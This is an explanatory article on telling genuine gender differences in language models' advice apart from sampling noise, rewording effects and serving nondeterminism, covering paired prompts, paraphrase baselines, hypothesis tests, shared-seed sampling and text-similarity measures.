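# Telling real gender differences from sampling noise in language models' free-text answers

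## What a gender swap tests, and why the same prompt gives different answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write a new text for every request. People ask them for advice on jobs, health and money, and often reveal their gender, either directly or through a name or pronoun. A gender swap is a common way to test whether that detail affects the advice. An auditor writes a prompt, makes a copy in which only the stated or implied gender changes, sends both to the model and compares the answers. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to Civil Rights era investigations of hiring and housing, in which the cases differed only in race or sex. Language models complicate the comparison because two answers to the same prompt will usually differ as well.

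This example uses invented figures, and later sections will return to it. An auditor sends a model a message in which the user says she is a 34-year-old woman, a company has offered her a job as an operations manager at $85,000 a year, and she wants to know how to respond. The auditor then sends the same text with "man" in place of "woman". The reply to the woman recommends thanking the employer, asking for the offer in writing and taking a few days to think. The reply to the man contains the same advice plus a paragraph on asking for $93,000, which looks like a clear case of bias.

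Suppose that 60 percent of the model's answers to this question recommend negotiating, whoever asks. Then in 24 percent of pairs (0.6 × 0.4), the man's answer will recommend it and the woman's will not, and in another 24 percent the reverse will happen. Nearly half of all pairs would appear to show a gender difference, even though gender caused none of them. An auditor who tried five prompts like this one would have about a 75 percent chance of finding at least one pair that seems to favour the man.

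A single pair is equally weak evidence that a model treats men and women alike. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked language models a question similar to the job-offer question 86,000 times, holding qualifications and job constant. The larger of their two experiments covered four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets to men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. But the gaps were small to medium relative to the spread of the answers, with Cohen's d (the gap divided by the standard deviation) between 0.14 and 0.56. If the recommended salaries roughly follow a bell curve, a random answer to a man would be higher than a random answer to a woman about 54 percent of the time at the bottom of that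 range and 65 percent at the top. Even at the top, the woman would get the higher figure in about one pair in three. Born and colleagues stress that each piece of advice was plausible on its own, and that users almost never see what an otherwise identical person of the other gender would have received.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the job-offer answer so far is "You should", the model might give "negotiate" a 60 percent probability and "accept" 40 percent (a real model would spread some probability over thousands of other tokens).

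A setting called temperature (T) controls how much these draws vary. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the 60–40 split becomes roughly 69–31, and at T = 2 it becomes 55–45. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one.

Every token depends on the ones before it, so drawing a different word near the start can lead to a different answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured this in GPT-3.5, now an old model. They took a finished response and, at each token, substituted every alternative that had at least a 5 percent chance, then let the model complete the text 30 times from there. In one physics question, when the model was about to write an acceleration, the digit 9 had a 54 percent chance and the digit 8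 had a 29 percent chance, and the choice between them almost entirely determined the final answer. In a film question, the correct actress remained the most likely answer until the response named someone else in its first step of reasoning, after which the wrong name dominated.

How often this happens depends on the task. Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one abrupt turn in 63 percent of responses to a letter puzzle, 43 percent of those to exam questions, 7 percent of short stories and none of the responses to a simple coin-flip puzzle. Stories are the closest of these to free-text advice, and their rate was low, but each story had to finish with one of two set endings, and the researchers tracked only which one it reached. By another measure from the same data, stories were less stable. On average, a story had only about a 27 percent chance of reaching its end without the model drawing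 a word that sharply changed the odds between the two endings. With 30 items per task and one model, this is weak evidence about how often long advice forks. It can fork because each word depends on the words before it. An answer that opens with "Before you sign" is more likely to go on to discuss negotiation than one that opens with "That's a solid offer".

Comparing one temperature-zero answer for each gender is a poor test, mainly because temperature zero shows only the most likely word at each step. If the chance of "negotiate" is 95 percent for men and 55 percent for women, the model writes "negotiate" for both, which hides a large difference. If the chances are 51 and 49 percent, the two answers can diverge completely because of a tiny difference. The systems that run the models can also introduce variation of their own, which the next section covers. Finally, chatbot users mostly get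 sampled answers, so an audit should test those.

### From two texts to two distributions

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat a model's response to a prompt as a distribution of answers, meaning all the texts the model could produce, each with its probability. An audit should test whether the distribution for the woman's prompt is the same as the distribution for the man's. Nobody can write out either distribution in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around 10^940 possible texts of 200 tokens. But an auditor can draw a sample from each by sending each prompt many times. The variance of an estimate from such a sample is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so collecting four times as many answers halves the typical error.

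Suppose, then, that the auditor sends each version of the job-offer prompt 50 times and counts the answers that recommend negotiating. The man's version yields 36, the woman's 25. (A single count ignores most of what an answer contains, and later sections deal with richer measures.)

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that the swap does not change the distribution of answers. If it holds, all 100 answers come from the same distribution, and the labels "man" and "woman" are arbitrary.

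The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. Of the 100 answers in the pool, 61 recommend negotiating. If we split the pool at random into two batches of 50, the number of such answers will differ between batches by 11 or more, in either direction, about 4 times in 100, so the p-value is 0.04. By convention, researchers call a p-value of 0.05 or less "statistically significant", though the cut-off is arbitrary.

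A p-value of 0.04 is calculated by assuming that the model treats men and women alike, so it can't be read as a 4 percent chance that it does, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They add that you can't tell from a small p-value which assumption failed. Gender may matter, or the auditor may have picked this prompt out of thirty because its first pair looked so bad, and then counted that pair among the 50. A significant gap may also be unimportant, since with enough data even a trivial gap will be statistically significant. Geiger and colleagues sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT and found significant gender gaps in the salary offers of all four, but the gaps were smaller than those between universities, between degree subjects or between the ChatGPT versions themselves. *Inferences of p-values,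 statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical education.

A *false positive* is finding a difference where there is none. Among prompts where men and women get the same distribution of answers, a cut-off of 0.05 will still flag up to 5 percent.

*Statistical power* is the chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a model recommends negotiating in 70 percent of its answers to men and 50 percent of its answers to women, which most people would consider a serious gap. With 10 answers per gender, the chance of detecting that gap at the 0.05 level is less than one in ten. With 50 per gender it is a little under half, and with 200 detection is nearly certain. A small audit that reports "no significant difference" may therefore have had little chance of finding one.

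### Difference, cause and justification

Audits often conflate whether the two sets of answers differ, whether gender caused the difference, and whether the difference is warranted. A p-value like the one above bears only on the first question.

Swapping the gender in a prompt also changes its wording, which can affect a model's answer, so a changed answer doesn't by itself show that gender was the cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9 percent of them. When they kept the gender the same and reworded one sentence, the answer changed in 14.1 percent.

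Even a difference well beyond sampling noise can have an unclear source. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had models rate the urgency of emergency patients. Changing a patient's gender and first name together altered 11.7 percent of Gemini-3-Flash's ratings, while resending the same case altered 0.4 percent. Under the combined swap, the model rated the female version less urgent 1.34 times as often as it rated the male version less urgent. This imbalance disappeared when the researchers changed the gender but kept the name. In DeepSeek-V3.1, changing the gender word alone produced an imbalance.

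A statistical test can't determine whether a difference between answers is warranted. A woman and a man who report the same abdominal pain should get different answers, because she may be pregnant and he may have a prostate problem. With enough samples, a test will return a tiny p-value for this difference, just as it would for biased salary advice, so the p-value can't distinguish the two cases. Yang and colleagues state that their method measures sensitivity to gender, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. Young and Matthews excluded 22 sex-linked cases from their paired comparisons, a decision that required medical knowledge. A later section covers how to handle such prompts in general.

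Much of the field has nonetheless treated every difference as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume groups should be treated the same. But identical answers can also be a failure. One of their counterexamples is US conscription law, which applies to men but not to women, so an answer that treats both the same is false. They also separate descriptive questions, which facts can settle, from normative ones, which depend on values that the auditor should state. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models that wrongly give identical answers may be able to recognise the relevant difference but default to equal treatment as the easier rule. In tests on ten models, prompts that had the model identify the difference before deciding did better.

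The job-offer case is harder than the conscription case. Born and colleagues consider the defence that the models are only predicting what each user wants, since women may, on average, care more about flexible hours and men more about pay. They reply that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own wishes is discrimination even when the average is accurate. That seems right for a user who asked only how to respond to an offer, but it is a moral argument, so more samples would not strengthen or weaken it.

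### Why not use a short test?

If a quick test of a model's associations, using one-word answers, predicted how the model behaves in long answers, auditors could skip sampling and comparing texts. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether it does.

Their short test, adapted from a standard benchmark, gave the model an opening such as "accountant is" and measured the probability that the next word would be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). They used 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For the long tests, they had models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, short profiles of imaginary users, and practice paragraphs for learners of English. They generated 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task, depending on the model, and counted how many were about men and how many about women.

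They used these shares to compute three scores, each averaged over the occupations. Neutrality is the absolute gap between the male and female shares. Skew is the male share minus the female share. Stereotype is the share that matches the occupation's majority gender minus the share that goes against it. They then ranked the models by each score and checked whether the short test gave the same order as the long ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no relation and −1 means the order is reversed.

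| Long task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The model that ranked least biased of the seven on the short test was not the least biased in any of the nine long comparisons. The result held when Lum and colleagues varied the prompt wording for the three Llama-2 models.

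The comparison covered only seven models, however, because two of the nine in the study did not expose the word probabilities that the short test needs. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate real relation. The models are also old, and the study measured whom they write about, not how they advise men and women who ask for help. The results still support Lum and colleagues' claim that nobody has yet shown the short tests to be a reliable stand-in for realistic use. The long tasks barely agreed with one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so an auditor who wants to know how a model advises women and men about job offers will have to collect answers about job offers.

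## Choosing what to compare a gender swap with

An auditor who sends the job-offer question many times for each gender will find some gap between the two sets of answers. To interpret that gap, the auditor has to know how much the answers change when the user's gender stays the same. This baseline can come from sending the same prompt again or from making an edit that shouldn't affect the advice. If the answers change as much in the baseline as they do in the gender swap, the auditor has no good reason to attribute the gap to gender.

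Four baselines are in use, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | Edit to the job-offer prompt | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | None | Random word choice and the serving system |
| Different name, same gender | "Emily" becomes "Sarah" | Sensitivity to names as such |
| Fixed irrelevant sentence | "I am writing this on a Tuesday." at the start | Sensitivity to added text |
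| Matched paraphrase | "how to respond" becomes "how to reply" | Sensitivity to a rewording of the same size |

The same-prompt baseline is the minimum comparison. At the 60 percent rate supposed earlier, two answers to one unchanged prompt disagree about negotiating 48 percent of the time, so answers to the gender-swapped prompts have to disagree more often than that. Exceeding this baseline is still weak evidence that gender matters, because almost any edit shifts the word probabilities a little. With enough samples, the effect of changing "woman" to "man" would exceed sampling noise even if gender itself had no influence on the advice.

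Changing the name but not the gender gives a stricter comparison for audits that signal gender through names. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this comparison to test how well older language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. It took 1,002 passages of fiction and made four versions of each, two with the original genders and two with the genders swapped. The two versions with the same genders differ only in which character has which name. Inconsistency is the share of version pairs in which the model gets one version right and the other wrong. *Counter-GAP* measures bias by subtracting the inconsistency for same-gender pairs from the inconsistency for opposite-gender pairs.

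Subtracting the same-gender disagreement rate from the opposite-gender rate removes the disagreement due to sampling noise. Suppose a model recommends negotiating with probability p to men and q to women, and each answer is an independent draw. An answer to a man and an answer to a woman disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the same gender disagree with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over the two genders. The difference is (p − q)², which is zero exactly when the model gives both genders the same chance. With 72 percent for men and 50 percent for women, opposite-gender pairs would disagree 50 percent of the time and same-gender pairs about 45 percent, so an auditor who looked only at the 50 percent would greatly overestimate the effect of gender.

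A fixed irrelevant sentence is easier to produce and works for any prompt. Yang and colleagues put "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of medical cases. But a fixed sentence adds the same amount of text whatever the size of the edit being tested. When they raised a patient's age by one year, which should hardly matter, the answers of the smaller of their two models changed less than when they added the sentence. The sentence also has to be irrelevant to the questions. Yang and colleagues asked the models, among other things, whether the patient could manage at home, and having a family member at the appointment might bear on that.

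To make a matched paraphrase, Yang and colleagues count the tokens that the gender swap changes, then have another model (GPT-5.2) reword about the same share of the original prompt while preserving its meaning. The model gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of that share. In one 58-token case, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase only changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache". Matching matters because larger rewordings change more answers, so comparing a one-word gender swap with a full rewrite would make the swap look harmless. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5 to 60 percent, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6 to 14 percent.

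Every gender swap changes both the gender and the particular words that convey it, which makes it a compound treatment in causal inference. Comparing the swap with a rewording of equal size that keeps the gender the same gives an estimate of how much the change in wording alone could have affected the answers.

### Collecting the answers

Suppose the auditor wants 50 answers to each gender's version of the job-offer prompt. Putting all the calls in random order, including those for the baseline prompts, lets any drift in the service affect every version alike. If the auditor instead sends the woman's prompt 50 times and then the man's 50 times, any change in the service between the two batches will look like a gender difference.

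The model version, temperature, system prompt, maximum length and any tools should stay the same throughout, with the version specified by a dated identifier where the provider offers one. Each call should open a new conversation, since a chatbot with memory might carry the user's gender over from one call to the next. It also helps to resend a few of the earliest prompts at the end, which may reveal changes during the run.

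The auditor should also collect extra answers to an unchanged prompt and set them aside as placebo pairs. The auditor randomly labels one answer in each pair "woman" and the other "man", then runs the whole analysis as if the labels were real. If the test compares batches, each pair consists of two batches of 50 answers to the same prompt. Any difference the auditor finds is a false alarm. With a cut-off of 0.05, about 10 of 200 placebo comparisons should come out significant, and if 30 do, something in the procedure is wrong. The check only works if these answers played no part in choosing the distance measure, the thresholds or the judge's instructions.

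### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

The same-prompt baseline is still needed at temperature zero, because the same prompt can produce different texts even without the random draw. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen model at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model adds a huge number of terms at every step, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the low-level software and how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. In mixture-of-experts models, which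 send each token through only some parts of the network, other users' requests can also affect which parts a token goes through. Most of these differences are too small to matter, but when the two most likely words are almost tied, a tiny difference determines which one the model writes, and everything after it may change.

Providers also differ from one another, and a single provider can change over time. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which some vendors' versions of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they called tools. They also describe a bug at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that went undetected for weeks and prevented the most likely words from being chosen, so that some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A provider can also update the model behind a name without telling its users. An outside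 auditor can usually detect these differences only through the model's answers.

The hospital triage audit by Young and Matthews shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. They ran all five models at temperature zero, and one of their prompts removed the patient's name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral, so the two versions of each case should have been the same text. Gemini-3-Flash rated the two versions differently only 0.5 percent of the time, but DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 11.9 percent of the time, almost the same as its 12.0 percent under the full swap of name and gender. Young and Matthews don't interpret this figure as serving noise, and they re-sent identical prompts as a check only to Gemini. But if the neutral versions really were identical, most of DeepSeek's changed ratings had nothing to do with gender. The evidence of a gender effect would then be in the direction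 of the changes. Under the full swap, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent 2.15 times as often as it rated the male version less urgent, compared with a ratio of 1.00 under the neutral prompt.

An odd pattern in their Gemini results may have a similar source. Changing only the gender words altered 19.2 percent of ratings, and changing only the name, to another of the same gender and race, altered 18.5 percent, but changing both altered just 11.7 percent. Young and Matthews suggest that a name and gender that match stabilise the rating. However, they ran the separate changes through one service (OpenRouter) and the combined swap through another (Ollama Cloud). They report exactly three OpenRouter outputs per case, one for each edited version, which leaves none for the original. If they compared edited cases from OpenRouter with originals from Ollama Cloud, part of the 18 to 19 percent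 comes from differences between the services. Either way, changing the name altered nearly as many ratings as changing the gender words, so the 19.2 percent alone is poor evidence of gender bias.

### What happens to published findings under a paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues applied their matched paraphrases to several medical and social tests in which gender or race had appeared to matter. On medical exam questions, the smaller of two models, with 8 billion parameters, changed 14.9 percent of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1 percent after a paraphrase. The larger model, with 70 billion, changed 7.4 percent after the swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant gap (p = 0.04). So the larger model showed some sensitivity to gender beyond the effect of rewording, though far less than the 7.4 percent alone would suggest.

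Their main test used MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical cases whose creators had reported that gender and writing style affect language models more than they affect doctors. For each case, two Llama 3.1 models answered whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a clinic visit, and whether they needed resources such as lab tests. The researchers edited the cases in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding "colorful" language such as exclamations. They measured the effect in five ways, which makes 120 tests.

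Two of the five measures, the flip rate and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, behave very differently. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the yes-or-no answer changes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities behind the answers and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the probability of "yes" falls from 95 to 85 percent, the most likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate will usually miss the change, but the divergence is about 0.02. In simulations, measures based on probabilities detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate rarely did.

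An edit had a significantly larger effect than its matched paraphrase in only 5 of the 120 tests, after correcting for the number of tests (a later section covers this correction). All five were for colorful language in the smaller model. None of the 60 gender tests was significant, and the differences had no consistent direction.

Yang and colleagues also tested the same edits against repeated sampling, with 10 answers per prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed differences larger than sampling noise, including the gender swap on two of the three questions in the larger model. Twelve of the 14, including both gender results, did not exceed the differences produced by paraphrasing. An auditor who used only the same-prompt baseline would have reported two gender effects that rewording could explain.

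The 12 out of 14 result should be interpreted with some care, because the two comparisons differ in more than their baseline. The test against sampling noise used sampled answers and checked for any difference between the prompts. The tests against paraphrases used either word probabilities or a majority vote over three answers, and checked for an effect larger than that of rewording, which is harder to show. Yang and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these differences. A cleaner experiment would also run the repeated-sampling test on the paraphrases and count how many produce differences larger than sampling noise.

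Their results also show that whether an effect exceeds sampling noise doesn't measure how large it is. On the question about managing at home, the gender swap changed both models' answers by almost the same amount (0.020 and 0.019 on the divergence scale), but the change was significant only in the larger model, whose repeated answers varied less.

Two further re-analyses concern older findings of discrimination. One uses Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases in which a patient needs pain treatment, with the patient's race, gender and name left open. The original Q-Pain study found that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, was more likely to deny treatment to some groups, notably Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of race and gender groups and found 5 significant differences. In 4 of those 5, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This casts only some doubt on race as the cause,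 because two effects can both be significant and still differ greatly in size.

DiscrimEval contains 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about someone, such as whether they should get a loan. Anthropic researchers used it and reported discrimination in Claude 2.0. In the two Llama models, changing the person from a man to a woman raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.21 and 0.33 on average. A rise of 0.33 would raise the chance of "yes" from 50 percent to about 58 percent. Yang and colleagues tested 14 changes of gender, race or age, and none had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. They describe this as a result about different models, so it doesn't contradict the original finding about Claude.

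So many null results might mean that the method can't detect anything. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?". The answer changed in 87 percent of cases in the smaller model and 96 percent in the larger one, far more than after a paraphrase. This shows that the method can detect a large effect, but it is little evidence that the method can detect a subtle one. Stronger evidence comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of real professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models had to decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. The gender swap had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase on all measures, although the share of answers it changed was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher.

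The sample in Bias in Bios was about 45 times as large as the one in MedPerturb, so a gender effect of the same small size could have gone unnoticed in 100 medical cases. Yang and colleagues interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish gender from rewording, which leaves open whether gender has an effect. They add that some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of a case, which would have made the baseline too high.

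### Is a paraphrase baseline too strict?

A more basic objection is that a consistent bias can go undetected if a gender swap must change answers more than a paraphrase does. Rewording may make one answer better and the next worse, so the changes cancel out over many prompts. A gender swap may change answers by the same amount, but always in the same direction. Women could then get worse advice on average even though no single swap changed an answer more than a rewording did.

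Suppose the job-offer audit has 100 prompts. A paraphrase raises the share of answers that recommend negotiating by 10 percentage points in 50 prompts and lowers it by 10 points in the other 50. Changing "man" to "woman" lowers the share by 10 points in 75 prompts and raises it by 10 points in 25. Both edits change the share by the same amount in every prompt, but the paraphrase's changes average out to zero, while answers recommend negotiating to women 5 points less often than to men on average. If we ignore the error in measuring each share, the standard error of that 5-point average is about 0.9 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

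Real audits show similar patterns. When Young and Matthews changed only the gender in the cases they gave DeepSeek, 11.0 percent of ratings changed, against 9.9 percent when they changed only the name. These rates are close, but about 61 percent of the changes after the gender swap made the woman's case less urgent than the man's. The changes after the name swap were split almost evenly between the two directions, although this split isn't strictly comparable because both versions had the same gender. The salary gaps that Born and colleagues found are also small relative to the spread of answers, but they favoured men in all four models.

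I̶n̶ reply, Yang and colleagues offer a regression that takes direction into account. For each biography in Bias in Bios, they compute the log-odds of "professor" after the gender swap and subtract the log-odds after the paraphrase. Call this difference Δ. They then set d to +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and estimate β in

Δ = β × d + error.

When half of the swaps go each way, the estimate of β is the average of d × Δ. Random effects of rewording average out. A consistent push towards "professor" from the paraphrases would also cancel, because it would be added for half of the biographies and subtracted for the other half.

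This last property matters because rewording effects don't always average out on their own. In the Q-Pain data, the paraphrases shifted the average probability of denying treatment across the 50 cases in all 28 comparisons (at the 0.05 level, before correction). The comparisons overlap and the model is old, but the result is evidence against assuming that rewording is harmless on average. An auditor should therefore start with some prompts from women and some from men and swap in both directions.

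For Bias in Bios, β was about −0.5 in both models, with p-values far below one in a billion. Making the person female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. Few answers changed, though, because a shift of 0.5 is small compared with the variation in log-odds between biographies (a standard deviation of 15 to 20). The regression is very good at detecting a consistent shift, but whether that shift matters in practice has to be judged separately.

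I think the objection holds against tests that measure only the size of a change, which produced most of Yang and colleagues' null results. In DiscrimEval, for example, they report the average shift in favour of women but don't test whether it differs from zero, so the 0 out of 14 result doesn't rule out a consistent preference. The regression overcomes the objection where an auditor can score each answer on a directional scale, such as recommended salary.

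Averages that keep the direction of each difference have the opposite weakness, which Xie and colleagues call bias cancellation. If a model favours men on half of the prompts and women on the other half, the average can be zero. In their data, BERT-large was right about 72.6 percent of masculine versions and 72.1 percent of feminine ones. That gap was not significant, but the model's inconsistency was significantly higher across genders than within them. An audit therefore needs both the average direction, to detect a consistent disadvantage, and the size of the changes compared with paraphrases, to detect effects that cancel out.

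### Carrying the design over to free text

The most sensitive measures in Yang and colleagues' study need the probability of each possible answer. That works for "yes" or "no", but career advice has no short list of possible answers, and providers of closed models such as Claude don't release the probabilities. An auditor can still compare a gender swap with paraphrases by using repeated samples instead of probabilities. The auditor words the prompt in several ways, writes each wording for both genders, and collects several answers to each version.

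With 10 wordings, 2 genders and 20 answers to each version, the job-offer audit needs 400 answers. They give three average distances:

- between answers to the same prompt, which reflect sampling noise alone
- between answers to different wordings with the same gender, which add the effect of rewording
- between answers to the same wording with different genders, which add the effect of the gender swap

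Comparing the last two average distances gives the free-text version of the paraphrase baseline. The next section explains how to measure distance between texts. To find the direction of a gender difference, the auditor can subtract the share of women's answers that recommend negotiating from the share of men's for each wording, then average these gaps over the wordings.

Using several wordings also makes the estimate more reliable. Suppose the true gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of s. With W wordings and n answers per version, the variance of the average gap is roughly

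s²/W + 2p(1 − p)/(W × n),

where p is the overall share of answers that recommend negotiating. More answers per version shrink only the second term. Take p = 0.6 and s = 10 percentage points. If the auditor spends all 400 answers on one wording, the typical error is about 11 points. Spread over 10 wordings, the same 400 answers give an error of about 6 points.

A single prompt wording can also mislead systematically, as Gao and Kreiss (2025) found in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*. They measured which pronouns six open models preferred for a person with, say, a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt was an instruction and whether it referred to "the word" that comes to mind or "the gendered pronoun". On a scale from 0 (the same preferences) to 1 (completely different ones), most models' preferences shifted by about 0.5 between versions. Prompts that looked more like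 a bias test produced more "they" and less "he". When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the scores changed significantly and in some cases reversed direction.

These edits mention gender, so they aren't harmless paraphrases, and choosing a pronoun for a stranger is a very different task from advising a user. The lesson still applies to the job-offer prompt, which should read like a real user's message and mention gender in passing. "As a woman, how should I respond?" makes gender the topic, which alone may change the answer.

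The words that express gender are worth varying too. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found that models were unusually likely to misread positive or neutral sentences as negative when the sentences described people as White. They suspect this happens because writers often mention that someone is Black but usually leave "White" unsaid, which makes a phrase such as "White president" odd in itself. They tested only race, but American texts show a similar pattern with gender, where "female CEO" is common and "male CEO" is rare.

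The problem is probably milder in the job-offer prompt, because a user might naturally write "I'm a 34-year-old man". An auditor can check by stating the gender in some prompts, implying it through a name or pronoun in others, and leaving it out of the rest. If men and women get different advice only when the prompt states the gender, this suggests the model is responding more to the phrase than to gender.

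For the paraphrase baseline, the edits should be as small as the gender swap, often a single word. To test whether a result holds beyond one phrasing, the auditor needs a second set of rewordings that differ as much as real users' messages do.

### Reusing the same random draws

All of these designs deal with sampling noise by collecting more answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces the noise by making the compared models share the same random draws. The same idea can apply to one model given two prompts.

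The method relies on how most serving software picks a word, which Karvonen and colleagues describe. The model gives every token a score. The software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly the probability the model gave it. A starting number called a seed determines all the random numbers. If the auditor uses the same seed for the woman's prompt and the man's, each token gets the same random number in both runs.

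Suppose the next word is either "negotiate" or "accept", and the chance of "negotiate" is 60 percent for the man and 50 percent for the woman. With separate draws, the two answers differ half the time, and in two fifths of those cases the woman gets "negotiate". With shared draws, they differ only 10 percent of the time, and always because the man gets "negotiate". The auditor therefore needs less than a fifth as many pairs with shared draws to estimate the 10-point gap equally well.

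Shared draws help less with long answers. Once the two texts differ by a word, each later draw is applied to a different context, and if one text has an extra word, the later draws no longer line up. The answers are then almost as noisy as answers sampled separately. Benz and colleagues found that shared draws can reduce the number of samples needed to compare different models on benchmarks. It is not known how much they would reduce it in a gender audit of free text.

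The auditor also needs control over the seed, which in practice often means running an open model. Even with the same seed, rounding differences can change the answer. When Karvonen and colleagues regenerated tokens with the same seed, more than 98 percent matched. If exactly 98 percent matched and mismatches were independent, fewer than 2 in 100 answers of 200 tokens would match in full. An auditor who uses shared draws should therefore send the same prompt twice with the same seed to see how often the answers differ.

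Shared draws also don't remove the effects of wording. A harmless paraphrase can change an answer under the same seed, just as a gender swap can, so Yang and colleagues treat shared draws and paraphrase comparisons as complementary. An auditor who pairs the woman's and man's answers by seed should also pair the answers to the original prompt and its paraphrase by seed.

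## Measuring how far two answers differ in meaning

The free-text version of the paraphrase baseline compares average distances between answers, so it depends on how the auditor measures distance. Two answers can share nearly every word and give opposite advice, or share hardly any and give the same advice. Suppose the model produces these three answers to the job-offer question:

- A: "Thank the employer, ask for the offer in writing and take a few days to think. You should negotiate the salary before you accept."
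- B: "Thank the employer, ask for the offer in writing and take a few days to think. You should not negotiate the salary before you accept."
- C: "Let the company know you appreciate this, get the terms on paper and don't rush your reply. Push for higher pay first."

A and C give the same advice, while B reverses the part about pay. An audit needs a measure that rates A as closer to C than to B, but most of the common measures are liable to rate A as closer to B.

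### Word overlap

The simplest measures count shared words. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. A and B share 21 of 22 words, which gives 0.95. A and C share only 4 of 38 ("the", "you", "and" and "for"), which gives 0.11.

ROUGE-L also accounts for word order. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides the length of that series by the average length of the two texts. The score is 0.98 for A and B and 0.13 for A and C. BLEU counts shared phrases of up to four words and has the same weakness.

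Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, turned such scores into fairness measures and built them into LangFair, a free software library. LangFair swaps the gendered words in each prompt, collects answers to both versions and averages the similarity between paired answers. It can measure similarity with ROUGE-L, BLEU or the cosine similarity of embeddings, which the next part explains.

In one of Bouchard's tests, five models completed 78 pairs of prompts such as "The man should work as ..." and "The woman should work as ...". The average ROUGE-L was between 0.20 and 0.29, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 when the same models summarised conversations. Bouchard concludes from the low scores that the models systematically respond differently to different groups. But a model can finish "The man should work as ..." in many ways, so two completions of the same prompt would also have little in common.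 His results table doesn't include a score for completions of the same prompt, although he could have computed one from the roughly 320 completions he collected for each prompt.

LangFair's fourth measure is less affected by sampling noise. It scores the tone of every answer and compares the two sets of scores as wholes, so random differences between individual answers largely average out. On the same prompts, its values ranged from 0.000 to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost no difference.

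### Sentence embeddings and BERTScore

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, so that texts with related content get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

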